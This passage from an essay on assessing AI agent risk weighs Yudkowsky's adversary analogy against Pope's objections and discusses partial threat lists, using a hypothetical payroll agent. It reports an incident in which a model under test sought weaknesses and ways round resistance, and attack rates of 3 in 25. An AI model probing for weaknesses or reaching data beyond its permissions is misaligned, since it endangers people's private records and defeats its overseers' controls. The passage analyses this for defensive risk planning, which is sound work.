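The payroll company could apply this by moving its backups to a network that the agent can't reach. It would no longer need to know whether the agent's skill is 6 or 9, or how many ways there are to decrypt a backup. But it would still be assuming that the two networks are separate. Anthropic's testers made a similar assumption about the internet and were wrong four times, so the company still needs a list of ways the separation could fail. That list is shorter and easier to check than a list of everything a clever agent might do.

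A short argument about the agent's own behaviour is much harder to find. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the decision procedures of modern AI systems as opaque and "evolved rather than designed". Although engineers can choose to store hashes, nobody can identify a part of a trained model that guarantees it will leave strangers alone.

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, rejects the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Unlike most engineers, security engineers face opponents who search for any flaw, and Pope argues that people who train an AI normally don't face such an opponent. He also considers machine learning a field with its own rules, where researchers learn what works mainly by experiment and intuitions from ordinary software are often misleading.

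If Pope is right that there is usually no adversary, an AI system's failures are closer to accidents, and measured failure rates are a reasonable guide to the risk. But a low average rate means little if Yudkowsky's analogy holds, because the system will search for the cases in which its safeguards fail.

The July incident supports each of them in part. Mythos 5 had no hostility towards the maintainer, and nobody had trained it to be an enemy. It still searched for a weakness and looked for a way round the resistance it met, because that was useful for its task. A defender can therefore face something that behaves like an adversary without anyone having intended to create one. However, AISI had asked the model to break into a network, so the incident is weaker evidence about an agent that answers questions about holidays. Experiments were also informative, as Pope would expect. They showed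 that one explicit prohibition prevented most of the attacks, which nobody could have deduced from a list of threats.

How reassuring that is depends on how much harm a single failure does. At a rate of 3 in 25, ten independent runs have a 72% chance of including at least one attack. A company might accept that risk if the result is a rude e-mail it can apologise for, but not if it is a published payroll file.

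### What a partial list can justify

Nobody has a nearly complete list of the ways an AI system can fail, but an incomplete list can still support some decisions. Jackson and colleagues write that a risk estimate based on selected scenarios may essentially be a lower bound, since the omitted scenarios can only add to the risk. Suppose the payroll company has decided to switch the agent off if the chance of a leak exceeds 1% a year. If the listed scenarios add up to 3%, and the estimates are sound, it can switch the agent off without looking for more scenarios. A total of 0.5% wouldn't show that the agent is safe, because the omitted scenarios could push the risk above 1%.

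A partial list can also help the company choose between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. Such agreement is more useful if the models don't share gaps. For example, if both leave out cooperation between agents, both will undervalue a safeguard against it.

The agent can carry out two of the scenarios in the payroll tree. Those two are reason enough to correct the mistaken permission and to stop employees from sharing codes in chat, even if the tree leaves out other threats. The tree doesn't justify leaving the backups where the agent can reach them, because a test score is the only reason to think the agent couldn't get the file.
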